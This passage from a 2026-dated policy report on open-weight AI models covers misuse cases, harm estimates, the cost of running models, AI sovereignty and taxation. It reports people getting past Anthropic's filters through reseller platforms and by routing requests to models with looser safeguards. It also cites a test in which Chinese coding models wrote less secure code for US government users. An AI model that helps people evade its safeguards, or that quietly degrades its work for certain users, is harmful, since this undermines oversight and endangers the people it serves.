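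In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was going to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that secretly gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other models with looser safeguards.

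In another case, the filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher studying dangerous influenza viruses to two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude gave that researcher mostly clerical help. But a customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

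The filters on closed models clearly do some good, but how much depends on how much weaker the blocked user's best alternative is. A filter achieves little if the user can switch to an open model that is nearly as capable. Each stronger open release therefore makes the safeguards on closed models less useful, even if nobody ever uses that release by itself to plan an attack.

Nobody would have known about these cases without monitoring. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that the people most interested in this kind of help include trained scientists with laboratories, whom the trial of novices didn't cover. Anthropic doesn't consider the cases evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

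### A calculation of added harm

The average yearly harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts, *N*, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, *p*, times the damage from a success, *D*. The harm that a release adds is the difference between the world with the release (1) and the world without it (0):

added harm = *N*₁ × *p*₁ × *D*₁ − *N*₀ × *p*₀ × *D*₀

The world without the release still contains jailbroken closed models, stolen accounts and older open models. All of the following numbers are invented.

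Suppose that without the release there are 10,000 hacking attempts a year, of which 2% succeed and do $200,000 of damage each. That is 200 successful attacks and $40 million of harm. If the release raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2.5%, there are 375 successful attacks and $75 million of harm, so the release adds $35 million of harm a year.

Defenders can use the model too. If they used it to lower attackers' success rate to 1.33%, the release would add no harm despite the extra 5,000 attempts. The same would be true if the success rate stayed at 2.5% but faster investigations, like the one at Hugging Face, cut the average damage to about $107,000.

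For biology, suppose there are two serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $200 million a year. If the release makes success 1.42 times as likely and changes nothing else, it adds $84 million a year. The 1.42 figure is the trial's estimate for a single laboratory task, and applying it to a whole attack is a big assumption.

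Because the three inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles the harm. The most important input is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Range tried | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking: attempts with the release | 11,000 to 50,000 | $15 million to $210 million |
| Hacking: success rate with the release | 1% to 4% | −$10 million to $80 million |
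| Hacking: damage per success | $100,000 to $400,000 | $17.5 million to $70 million |
| Biology: attempts with the release | 2 to 4 | $84 million to $368 million |
| Biology: increase in the chance of success | 0.74 to 2.62 times | −$52 million to $324 million |
| Biology: chance of success without the release | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 | $8.4 million to $420 million |
| Biology: damage per success | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $84,000 to $840 million |

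In hacking, the number of attempts matters most. An attempt takes very little effort with a model, and one person can direct many agents at once, so the number could grow several times over. Whether the release does net harm or net good depends on the success rate, because both attackers and defenders affect it.

In biology, the estimate of added harm depends most on the damage per successful attack. A pandemic does thousands of times more damage than a contained outbreak, and no test of a language model can narrow that range. The baseline chance of success is the second most important factor. The increase that Hong and colleagues measured has a much narrower range, although the range for a 2026 model could be wider and higher.

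The biological average also doesn't show how rare a successful attack is. With these numbers, one would happen about once in 5,000 years without the release and once in 3,500 years with it, a change nobody could detect by counting attacks. In the invented hacking example, successful attacks rise from 200 a year to 375, which investigators could notice within months if victims reported them.

### Measurements that could change minds

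The most useful figure for hacking would be the share of successful attacks that used an open model. Victims may not be able to tell this from their logs, as Hugging Face discovered, but police who seize an attacker's machine could record which models were on it. If many attacks used open models and came from people who had previously failed to get past the safeguards on closed ones, supporters of publishing weights would have to accept that it adds harm. Withholding weights would look much less useful if most attackers kept using stolen accounts on stronger closed models.

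AISI could also repeat its simulated attack with defenders on the network, giving them an open model in some runs and only closed models with their normal filters in others. This would test whether open weights help the defence as much as their supporters expect. AISI should fine-tune the attacking model first, since a determined attacker would.

For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with a 2026 open model whose refusals they had removed. They would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. Little or no difference between the groups, with a narrow confidence interval, would weaken the argument that models should be withheld because they might help novices. A doubling or tripling of the completion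 rate would strengthen it considerably.

A second trial should recruit people with some laboratory training, because the scientists in Anthropic's cases were not novices. People with training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they might gain more from the same model. Even if the gain were large, the trial would not show how many people are trying to cause harm. The new US policy requires DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders, and those reports could give a first rough count.

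## Whether free weights spread power when computing hardware is scarce

Free weights spread power among businesses and governments that can afford the hardware to run them, but they do much less for individuals. Renting the hardware for one of the best open models costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so individuals have to use someone else's machines or settle for a weaker model. Supporters of open release hope it will stop a few companies from controlling the AI that does most work. It does end one kind of control, because nobody can withdraw a model that other people have copied.

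### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The chips have to hold all of a model's weights at once, so the minimum memory is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter.

For Kimi K3 at four bits, that is 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot keeps the attention layers and some other parts at higher precision. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six of them could hold the files. The chips also need memory for every conversation in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight chips, far fewer than the 64 or more that Moonshot suggests.

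Eight of Nvidia's earlier B200 chips have about 25 gigabytes too little memory for K3, according to the cloud company Spheron, so an operator needs 16. Another cloud company, Hyperstack, ran K3 on 32 of the still older H100s, at $64 an hour. But DigitalOcean points out that chips of that generation have to convert the four-bit weights to a larger format before calculating, so using four-bit weights saves memory but doesn't increase speed.

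In *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB300 system processes 169 times as many tokens per chip as the older H200 when each user receives 107 tokens a second. The gap is probably smaller for users who accept slower answers. Still, a university or government with many old chips has much less computing power than one with the same number of new chips.

Spheron lists a server with eight B300s at about $46.72 an hour, or roughly $409,000 a year if it runs continuously. A large cloud company that owns its chips pays much less. SemiAnalysis estimates its cost at $2.26 per chip-hour, or about $18 an hour for the same eight chips. Part of the difference covers idle time and small contracts, but someone who downloads a free model may still pay a good deal to whoever owns the hardware.

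### How much work one server can do

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports K3's speed on recorded sessions of coding agents. Each chip processed 6,083 tokens a second while each user received 50 tokens a second. At that rate, eight chips process about 175 million tokens an hour.

Most of those are tokens the model reads. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* explains that an agent resends its whole history at every turn, and the server reuses most of its earlier calculations from a cache. The same comparison lists about ten simultaneous sessions for the B300 at nearly the same speed. If that figure is for one eight-chip server, the server generates only about 1.9 million tokens an hour, or 1% of the total.

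The amount of human work a server can replace in an hour is

human-hours per machine-hour = (*T* × *h* × *s*) / *k*,

where *T* is the number of tokens the server processes in an hour, *h* is how many hours a person needs for the task, *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *k* is the number of tokens per attempt.

Most of these inputs come from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, and the institute's tests of other open models used up to 100 million tokens per run. That gives 175 × 20 × 0.1 / 100, or 3.5 human-hours per machine-hour. At Spheron's price, an hour of expert work costs about $13. But with only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low.

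Office work needs a different count. Take the earlier invented example, a two-hour task that the model completes half the time, reading a million new tokens and writing 200,000. Dividing 175 million by 1.2 million suggests 146 attempts an hour, but that is far too many. A sixth of this task's tokens are written, compared with 1% in the coding sessions, and writing takes much longer per token than rereading cached text. Counting only written tokens gives a more realistic figure:

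| Task | Tokens per hour | Human hours per task | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Human-hours per machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 175 million, read and written | 20 | 10% | 100 million, read and written | 3.5 |
| Invented office task | 1.9 million written | 2 | 50% | 200,000 written | 9.5 |

The server can run 168 hours a week, so these figures correspond to about 15 and 40 people working 40-hour weeks. A small company could therefore do much more work with one server if it has enough suitable tasks and people to check the results.

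It also needs people who know how to run the server. The cloud company Lambda tested a plain set-up with 16 B200s and 32 simultaneous requests. Each request produced a token about every 103 milliseconds, for a total of 1.1 million output tokens an hour. Per chip, that is less than a third of the B300 figure. The workload and chips were different, so tuning explains only some of the gap.

### One server against a laboratory's fleet

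A company with 100,000 chips as good as the B300 could run K3 on 12,500 eight-chip servers and do 12,500 times as much work with it as a business with one server. That many chips is within the range that developers use to train leading models.

The company might also have a better model. The best closed models completed the simulated attack in six or seven runs out of ten, while K3 completed it in one. If they needed as much computing per run as K3, the company's advantage on that task would grow to roughly 80,000 times. Publishing the better model would remove the difference in success rates, but the company would still have 12,500 times as many servers.

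How much a shortage of hardware matters depends on what people want the model for. A clinic that needs help with its letters and appointments can do the work on one server, and it is no worse off if a laboratory has thousands more. But a newspaper trying to answer a large volume of propaganda, or a small company competing to discover a drug, may be overwhelmed by a rival that can run thousands of copies. Publishing the weights therefore gives people more independence in their own work than in direct competition with those who own far more hardware. This also limits the argument that open weights prevent a small group from seizing power, since courts and opposition parties would need enough chips as well as the same model to resist one.

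### Models that run on a laptop

A small model avoids most of these costs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters, so its weights take up a little over 10 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and can fit on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

For a single user, speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read the weights, because it has to read the active ones again for every token. The upper limit is

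tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the active weights.

The small model uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, or 1.8 gigabytes. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could therefore write up to 55 tokens a second, about as fast as each user of the K3 server receives them. K3 has 52 gigabytes of active weights, so the same laptop would write fewer than two tokens a second even if it had enough memory to hold the whole model.

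The laptop's owner pays no fee per token, keeps every document private and can work offline. But K3 has more than 130 times as many parameters, and its results on professional work don't carry over to a model this small. The small model is better suited to summaries, translation and simple drafts that the user can check.

K3's abilities might eventually fit on a laptop too. If the model size needed for a given level of ability fell tenfold every two years, as the cost of training a model equal to GPT-3 did, the size needed to match K3 would fall from 1.4 terabytes to 14 gigabytes in four years. This is only a loose guide, because it applies a trend in training cost to model size. The best models would also have improved by then.

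### Who gains from a published model

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why “open” AI systems are actually closed* (*Nature*, 2024) that opening a model does little by itself to reduce the concentration of power, because a few large companies still control the computing power, data and access to customers. They add that those companies can even profit when other people improve what the companies give away.

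K3 supports much of that argument, but it also shows that the gains can go to more than a few American companies:

| Group | What it gains from a strong published model | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | More customers who need new chips | Better chips from rivals |
| Cloud hosts | A product they did not pay to develop | Competition from other hosts, and the licence |
| Model developers | Users, reputation and sales of their own service | Hosts that offer the same model |
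| Businesses | Lower prices, private copies and freedom to fine-tune | Hardware, staff and uneven demand |
| Individuals | Cheaper services and small models of their own | The best models do not fit on their computers |
| States | A model that no foreign government can switch off | Imported chips and uncertain successors |

Chip makers gain no matter which host wins. K3 also runs on AMD's MI355X, so Nvidia has a competitor, but not yet an equal one. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* puts the AMD chip at 1,622 tokens a second and 26 cents per million tokens, compared with 6,083 tokens a second and 10 cents for Nvidia's B300.

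Hosting is more open to newcomers. Google Cloud supported K3 from the day its weights came out, and so did Umans, a small host. *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how Umans served the model from the public download without a partnership with Moonshot. The software is also shared. Moonshot published code that speeds up K3's attention layers, an outside programmer improved it, and the vLLM team tested and added those improvements within a day. In this case, no large company controlled everything needed to run the model.

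Moonshot earns substantial revenue even though it publishes its models' weights. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that the company's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August and that it raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion.

Businesses can often save money by buying tokens from a host instead of running the model themselves. At K3's list prices, the tokens an eight-chip server can process in an hour would cost at least $80, even if every input token came from the cache. Renting the server for $46.72 an hour is cheaper only if it is busy at least 58% of the time. If a tenth of the input were new, the hosted price would rise to about $127 and the threshold would fall to 37%. A company that uses the model only during a 40-hour week keeps its server busy 24% of the time, so buying tokens is cheaper in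 either case.

Large hosts can combine the demand of many customers and keep their machines busy day and night, an advantage that publishing a model's weights does not remove. The analyst firm theCUBE Research warns that a company without the skill to run a model must outsource the work, and so loses some of the control that open weights were supposed to provide. The company can still move to another host that offers the same model, which a customer of a closed model often can't do.

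### How an alternative helps people who never use it

Open weights can also limit what the owner of a closed model charges. A customer will stay with the closed model as long as

closed price ≤ open price + cost of switching + value of the closed model's extra quality.

Suppose an open model can do a job for $10, switching would cost the equivalent of $2 per job, and the closed model's better work is worth another $5. The closed developer can charge up to $17 before the customer leaves. The customer benefits from the open model even if the developer keeps the price at $17 and nobody switches.

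Recent prices give this argument some support. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The two models are the same size, and rivals released strong models between the two launches. Competition probably helped lower the price, though better software could also have lowered it.

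The effect on closed models is less clear. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a November 2026 US House report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). This gap suggests either that customers value the best closed models highly or that many find it hard to switch. Per-token prices can also exaggerate the difference, because a better model may need fewer attempts.

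An alternative supplier can get a customer better terms as well as a better price. Ethiopia once relied on one Chinese supplier for its telephone network. Lawfare recounts that Ethiopia regained its bargaining power only after it split the next contract between that supplier and Huawei. An open model gives customers of a closed model a similar choice. But Huawei is also Chinese, so Ethiopia gained power over the companies while still depending on China.

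Customers of a closed developer can less credibly threaten to switch to an open model when computing hardware is scarce. One customer can switch easily, but if the developer raises its prices for everyone, millions of customers may look for companies to host open models at the same time. Those hosts might not have enough chips, and they could raise their own prices. Open weights therefore limit a closed developer's power most when there is spare computing capacity.

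### How much people use open models

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens in 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many different models. They estimated that users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models that were cheaper and at least as good.

Use of open models has grown quickly since then. According to the House report, they received 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter in August 2026, and most of those open models were Chinese. The Manhattan Institute cites figures for OpenRouter as a whole, where Chinese open models had 1.2% of tokens in late 2024. By April 2026, Chinese developers handled more than 45% of the weekly total. American businesses account for some of this growth. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they use Chinese open models,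 and the coding company Anysphere built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

OpenRouter, however, is a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers want to switch between models, so they are more likely to try open ones than a company with a large OpenAI contract. But its figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines, and Uren notes the report's warning that this omission could drastically understate the use of Chinese models.

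Open models' share of tokens can also be much larger than their share of spending. If they handle 60% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they account for only about 13% of spending. Open models could therefore do most of the routine work while the developers of closed models keep most of the revenue. Much of what customers pay for open models would also go to hosts and chip makers rather than to the developers who trained the models.

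### When one country relies on another's weights

Few developers publish models near the frontier, and most of them are Chinese. The Atlantic Council says the strongest open models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. Many governments see these models as protection against the United States, which showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), the interruption was brief but worldwide. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the reaction abroad focused mostly on America's “kill switch” and less on whether the models were dangerous.

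A government that has already downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or Moonshot decides, but it can't count on getting the next version. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by The Wire China (2026). The options went as far as barring public release. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had already warned that Chinese state support for open models might not last.

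A developer that keeps publishing weights still decides what its foreign users receive. Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, but it had deliberately left out cybersecurity training data. Moonshot reported that the model solved 81% of the problems on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without that restriction. A foreign government that wanted the stronger version to defend its networks had no way to get it.

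National AI projects often depend on different developers than businesses do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, counts 50 language-model projects by January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work.

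Some of those projects used more than one, for a total of 36 disclosed choices:

| Model family | Country | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 |
| Gemma | United States | 6 |
| Qwen | China | 5 |
| Whisper | United States | 3 |
| Other | Not specified | 1 |

Qwen was growing fastest. It had appeared in only one project before 2025, then in one new project every quarter of that year, in Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. But by mid-2026 Llama was still the most common base, and three-fifths of the foreign bases were American, according to CNAS (2026). This differs from OpenRouter probably in part because a national model takes a long time to build, while a business can switch models in an afternoon.

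Meta and Alibaba, which make the Llama and Qwen models, have both shown signs of becoming less open. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after it crossed the company's threshold for high risk in biology and chemistry, though Meta has since promised to release a later version. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen, yet in July Alibaba announced that its new Qwen3.8-Max would be open-weight. Governments can't plan a national service around promises that change this often. CNAS returned to the subject in October 2026 with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a note on what less access to open models would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on.

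A downloaded model can also carry risks that its user can't see. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence that China has planted a backdoor in a model, but it is hard to prove that a model doesn't have one. DoorDash limits the risk by treating everything the model produces as untrusted, which a careful user should do with American models too.

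Free weights do little to make up for a shortage of hardware, as Europe's position shows. Europe has 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has about 75%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. If both used all of it to run the same open model, the United States could run around 14 times as many copies. The think tank argues that Europe would exchange one dependence for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. It wants governments to use part of the European Union's €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to support European open models, without requiring them where closed ones are clearly better. This could provide a steadier supply of new open models, though Mistral's models are six to twelve months behind the leaders and cost more per token.

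Complete independence is unrealistic for almost every country. More than three-fifths of the projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Brookings (2026) recommends “managed interdependence”, in which a country maps what it depends on, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and makes sure it can move its work between them. Open weights help with this because a country can change hosts without changing models, but it still depends on one chip manufacturer if all the hosts need that manufacturer's chips.

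Countries also have to decide which work needs the most capable models. A tax office that sorts letters with K3 can keep using it for years, because the letters won't get much harder to sort. A cyber defence agency needs models as capable as those its attackers use, so an old copy soon stops being enough. Stanford FSI expects that countries may use open models for most purposes and still seek guaranteed access to American models for a few special tasks. But many governments don't trust the United States to keep such a guarantee, and countries without minerals, energy, data or a large market have little to offer in return.

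## What cheap open models do to profits, wages and taxes

When an AI model replaces a worker, who keeps the money saved depends on whether the model is closed or open. If a closed model has no rival, its developer can take almost all of the saving. Companies that host an open model compete with each other, which pushes the price down towards the cost of computing and leaves most of the saving to employers and their customers. Governments therefore need different taxes in each case to collect a share.

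### Who keeps the savings from one task

In the invented office task described earlier, a person takes two hours at $40 an hour, which costs $80. The model succeeds half the time, so an acceptable result takes two attempts on average. Someone spends a quarter of an hour checking each attempt, which adds $20 per result. A rented eight-chip server costs $46.72 an hour and can make about 9.5 attempts an hour, so the computing costs about $5 per attempt, or $10 per result. Using the model therefore costs about $30 per result, a saving of about $50.

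| | Closed model with no rival | Kimi K3's list price | Hosts competing at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $30 | $6 | $5 |
| Employer's cost per result, with checking | $80 | $32 | $30 |
| Employer keeps | $0 | $48 | $50 |
| Seller keeps, after computing costs | $50 | $2 | $0 |

The owner of the closed model can charge up to $30 per attempt before the person becomes cheaper. In practice it would charge a little less, because employers need some saving to make reorganising the office worthwhile.

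An employer that uses an open model may not keep the $50 it saves for long. Its rivals can run the same model and cut their prices to win its clients, who then get most of the saving. If servers are scarce, their owners could take the saving instead by charging more, since an employer could pay up to $285 an hour for the $46.72 server before a person became cheaper.

### What happened to Kimi's price

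Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.95 and $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. At K2.6's prices, an attempt at the office task would have cost $1.75 instead of $6. The Decoder took the increase as a sign that the period of very cheap Chinese AI was ending.

The increase is compatible with price competition, because K3 is a bigger and better model and only Moonshot was serving it at launch. Prices after other hosts got the weights are a better test of competition. Most hosts matched Moonshot's price at first, but K3.1 Pro, the successor of the same size, has a lower price, at which an attempt costs $4. That is less than the $5 of computing on a rented server but about twice what a large company with its own chips would pay. These costs are rough, but they suggest that the price has moved towards cost without reaching it.

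Open models also differ greatly in price. In July, a million output tokens cost $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Kimi K3 costs 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4, so even developers of open models can charge more for a better one.

### Why customers still pay for closed models

Closed developers' revenue kept growing in 2026 despite these rivals. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Moonshot's model scored within three points of Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index, but Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion only in August, so Anthropic was earning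 roughly 65 times as much.

Open models may still have held prices down despite these figures, because the whole market was growing and closed developers might have charged even more without open competitors. A company with revenue can also lose money. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that Anthropic is "bleeding cash".

One reason to pay more is that failed attempts waste the checker's time. With K3, an acceptable result in the example costs $32. A closed model that succeeds 80% of the time would cost the customer the same at a price *c* per attempt where

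(*c* + 10) / 0.8 = 32,

which gives $15.60, or 2.6 times K3's price. If the checker earns $100 an hour instead of $40, the closed developer can charge $24.60. A better model is therefore worth most in fields such as law, where checking is expensive.

At list prices, the same number of tokens would cost $20 with Claude Fable 5 and $11 with GPT-5.6 Sol. To match K3's cost per result with the $40 checker, Fable would have to succeed 94% of the time and Sol 66%. With the $100 checker, Fable would have to succeed only 73% of the time.

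But models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Sol's output tokens cost twice as much as K3's, yet on the Intelligence Index Sol cost $1.04 per task and K3 cost $0.94, so a customer who switched from Sol to K3 would have saved only about 10%. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task, a much bigger saving for anyone whose work it can do.

Many businesses will probably use both kinds because of these differences and the cost of switching. DoorDash's technology chief said in July that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, Gordon reports.

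### Employees and owners of small firms

Suppose the owner of a bookkeeping firm pays an employee $1,600 a week, at $40 an hour, to do 20 of these tasks. With an open model priced at cost, the same work costs $600, with $200 going to computing and $400 to wages for ten hours of checking. The owner gains $1,000 a week and the employee loses $1,200. With a closed model priced just below the employee's wage, the owner would gain almost nothing and have little reason to switch. Cheap open models can therefore speed up the replacement of workers even when they are no more capable than closed ones.

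Lower prices could also bring back some of the work. Each result now takes half an hour of human time instead of two hours, so the firm would have to sell four times as many to keep its employee fully occupied. If it passed on the whole saving and cut its price from $80 to $30, sales would quadruple only if demand were quite responsive, rising by about 1.4% for each 1% cut in price. If clients kept spending the same total amount, sales would rise to 2.7 times their earlier level and a third of the hours would still disappear. A monopolist's price would keep the cost of bookkeeping the same, so clients would have no reason to buy more.

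The employee could also start a competing firm with the same model, since the weights are free and a hosted copy costs a few dollars per task. Some people would do well this way, but thousands of other bookkeepers could do the same, and the competition would lower everyone's prices and shrink the owner's extra profit.

Employment data for 2026 doesn't yet show mass replacement of workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites research finding that AI development lowered workers' share of income across European regions. It also describes AI's economic effects as disappointing so far, outside narrow uses such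 as coding and telemarketing.

None of these findings isolates the effect of open models. To do that, researchers could compare employers that switched to an open model soon after its release with similar employers that stayed with closed ones. The comparison would be imperfect because employers that switch may already be more eager to cut costs.

### Lost taxes on wages

Taxes on labour provide roughly 75% of US federal tax revenue, according to The Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that employers who replace staff with AI save payroll tax as well as wages. That tax pays for retirement and health programmes that displaced workers may need. In the office example, wages fall from $80 to $20 per result. At a combined payroll tax of about 15%, close to the US rate, the government loses $9 per result.

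If labour's share of national output falls far enough, higher tax rates on the remaining wages can't make up for the lost revenue. Revenue from a wage tax, as a share of output, is the tax rate times labour's share. If workers receive 60% of output, a 30% tax raises 18% of output. If their share falls to 20%, the same tax raises 6%, and getting back to 18% would take a 90% tax even if nobody worked less. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows formally that the most a government can raise from taxing wages approaches zero as labour's share approaches zero.

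Several proposals would make AI companies pay instead. Amodei has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different unemployment rates. With unemployment at around 5%, it would let people's government-backed savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. It reserves new taxes, basic income and public wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment.

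The "relevant companies" are easy to name as long as only a few developers sell the models. But when a bank runs K3 on its own servers, the relevant company could be Moonshot, the chip owner or the bank. Faivre and Cen warn that developers and users are already hard to tell apart, because most businesses train a model further before they use it. They also mention exempting open-weight models from taxes aimed at harm done for profit. If a tax on replacing workers had that exemption, the bank could avoid the tax by switching to an open model and still dismiss the same people.

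### When no company earns a windfall

The Windfall Clause is an older proposal for a voluntary but binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profit. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed it for a future in which a few companies earn most of the money from AI. In their example, what a company owes depends on its profit as a share of world output:

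| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe about 0.21% of world output, or a tenth of its profits. If ten companies split the same profits equally, they would together owe only 0.01% of world output, and 20 companies would owe nothing. If competition turned the profits into lower prices, the companies would have no profits to give away.

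The thresholds are also very high. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the clause starts to apply at over $100 billion of profit. OpenAI would owe nothing even if all of its reported $70 billion in revenue were profit. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause for unlikely, extreme cases. Its advantage over most taxes is that the money could go to people in any country. But it is designed to protect against a monopoly, which strong open models make less likely.

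### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of America's largest AI companies. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). His office estimates that the resulting fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Mollenkamp (*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, 2026) thinks the bill is unlikely to become law, but members of the Trump administration were already discussing public stakes.

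Anthropic has offered a much smaller stake. It has promised to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and another 2% each time the company grows by 50% over a baseline. TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* puts the first contribution at close to $50 billion if Anthropic is worth a trillion dollars. A 5% dividend on that would pay each American about $7 a year.

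Both funds would shrink if cheap open models cut the companies' profits. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, but a fund that owns half the shares would lose money along with the other shareholders. If the shares fell by half, the $1,000 dividend would become about $500. The bill also wouldn't cover a bank that runs K3 for its own staff, because the bank would have no AI revenue, only lower costs.

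Public stakes in closed AI companies could also give a government a financial reason to restrict open models, since its dividend would depend on those companies staying profitable. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may themselves want insurance against Chinese competition and weak profits.

### Taxing consumption, capital or computing

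Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes, such as VAT and sales tax, should become the main source of revenue as wages lose importance. If people consume three quarters of what the economy produces, a 24% tax on that spending raises the same 18% of output as the wage tax did. The tax applies whether the goods came from workers, Claude or a private copy of K3. If an open model saves a client $50, the client pays the tax when it spends that money on something else.

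People who have lost their jobs would pay this tax too. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the revenue therefore funds an equal payment to everyone. If all of it went to that payment, anyone who spent less than average would receive more than they paid in tax.

A token tax is a charge on what AI models produce. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for one and outlines a three-stage audit to enforce it. Auditors could check the records of a company that sells tokens much more easily than those of thousands of businesses running models on their own servers. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid much of this problem by taxing tokens only when consumers buy them. Taxing business use would make production less efficient, and the tax office already collects VAT on what businesses sell. The main people who would escape the tax are those running small models on their own laptops.

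A tax on computing would apply to any chips in a data centre, whichever model they ran. In the office example, the server produces about 4.75 acceptable results an hour, so replacing the $9 of payroll tax lost on each result would require a tax of about $43 per server-hour. That would nearly double the cost of renting the server. At $39 per result, the model would still be much cheaper than the person, so the tax would raise money without saving the job. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might move their computing abroad. A tax that also covered scientific or medical computing would raise costs for work that doesn't replace anyone.

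Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes to taxes on computing as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, because taxes on computing discourage investment in useful machines. If AI systems themselves used up a growing share of resources, consumption taxes would not cover that share. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax those systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model.

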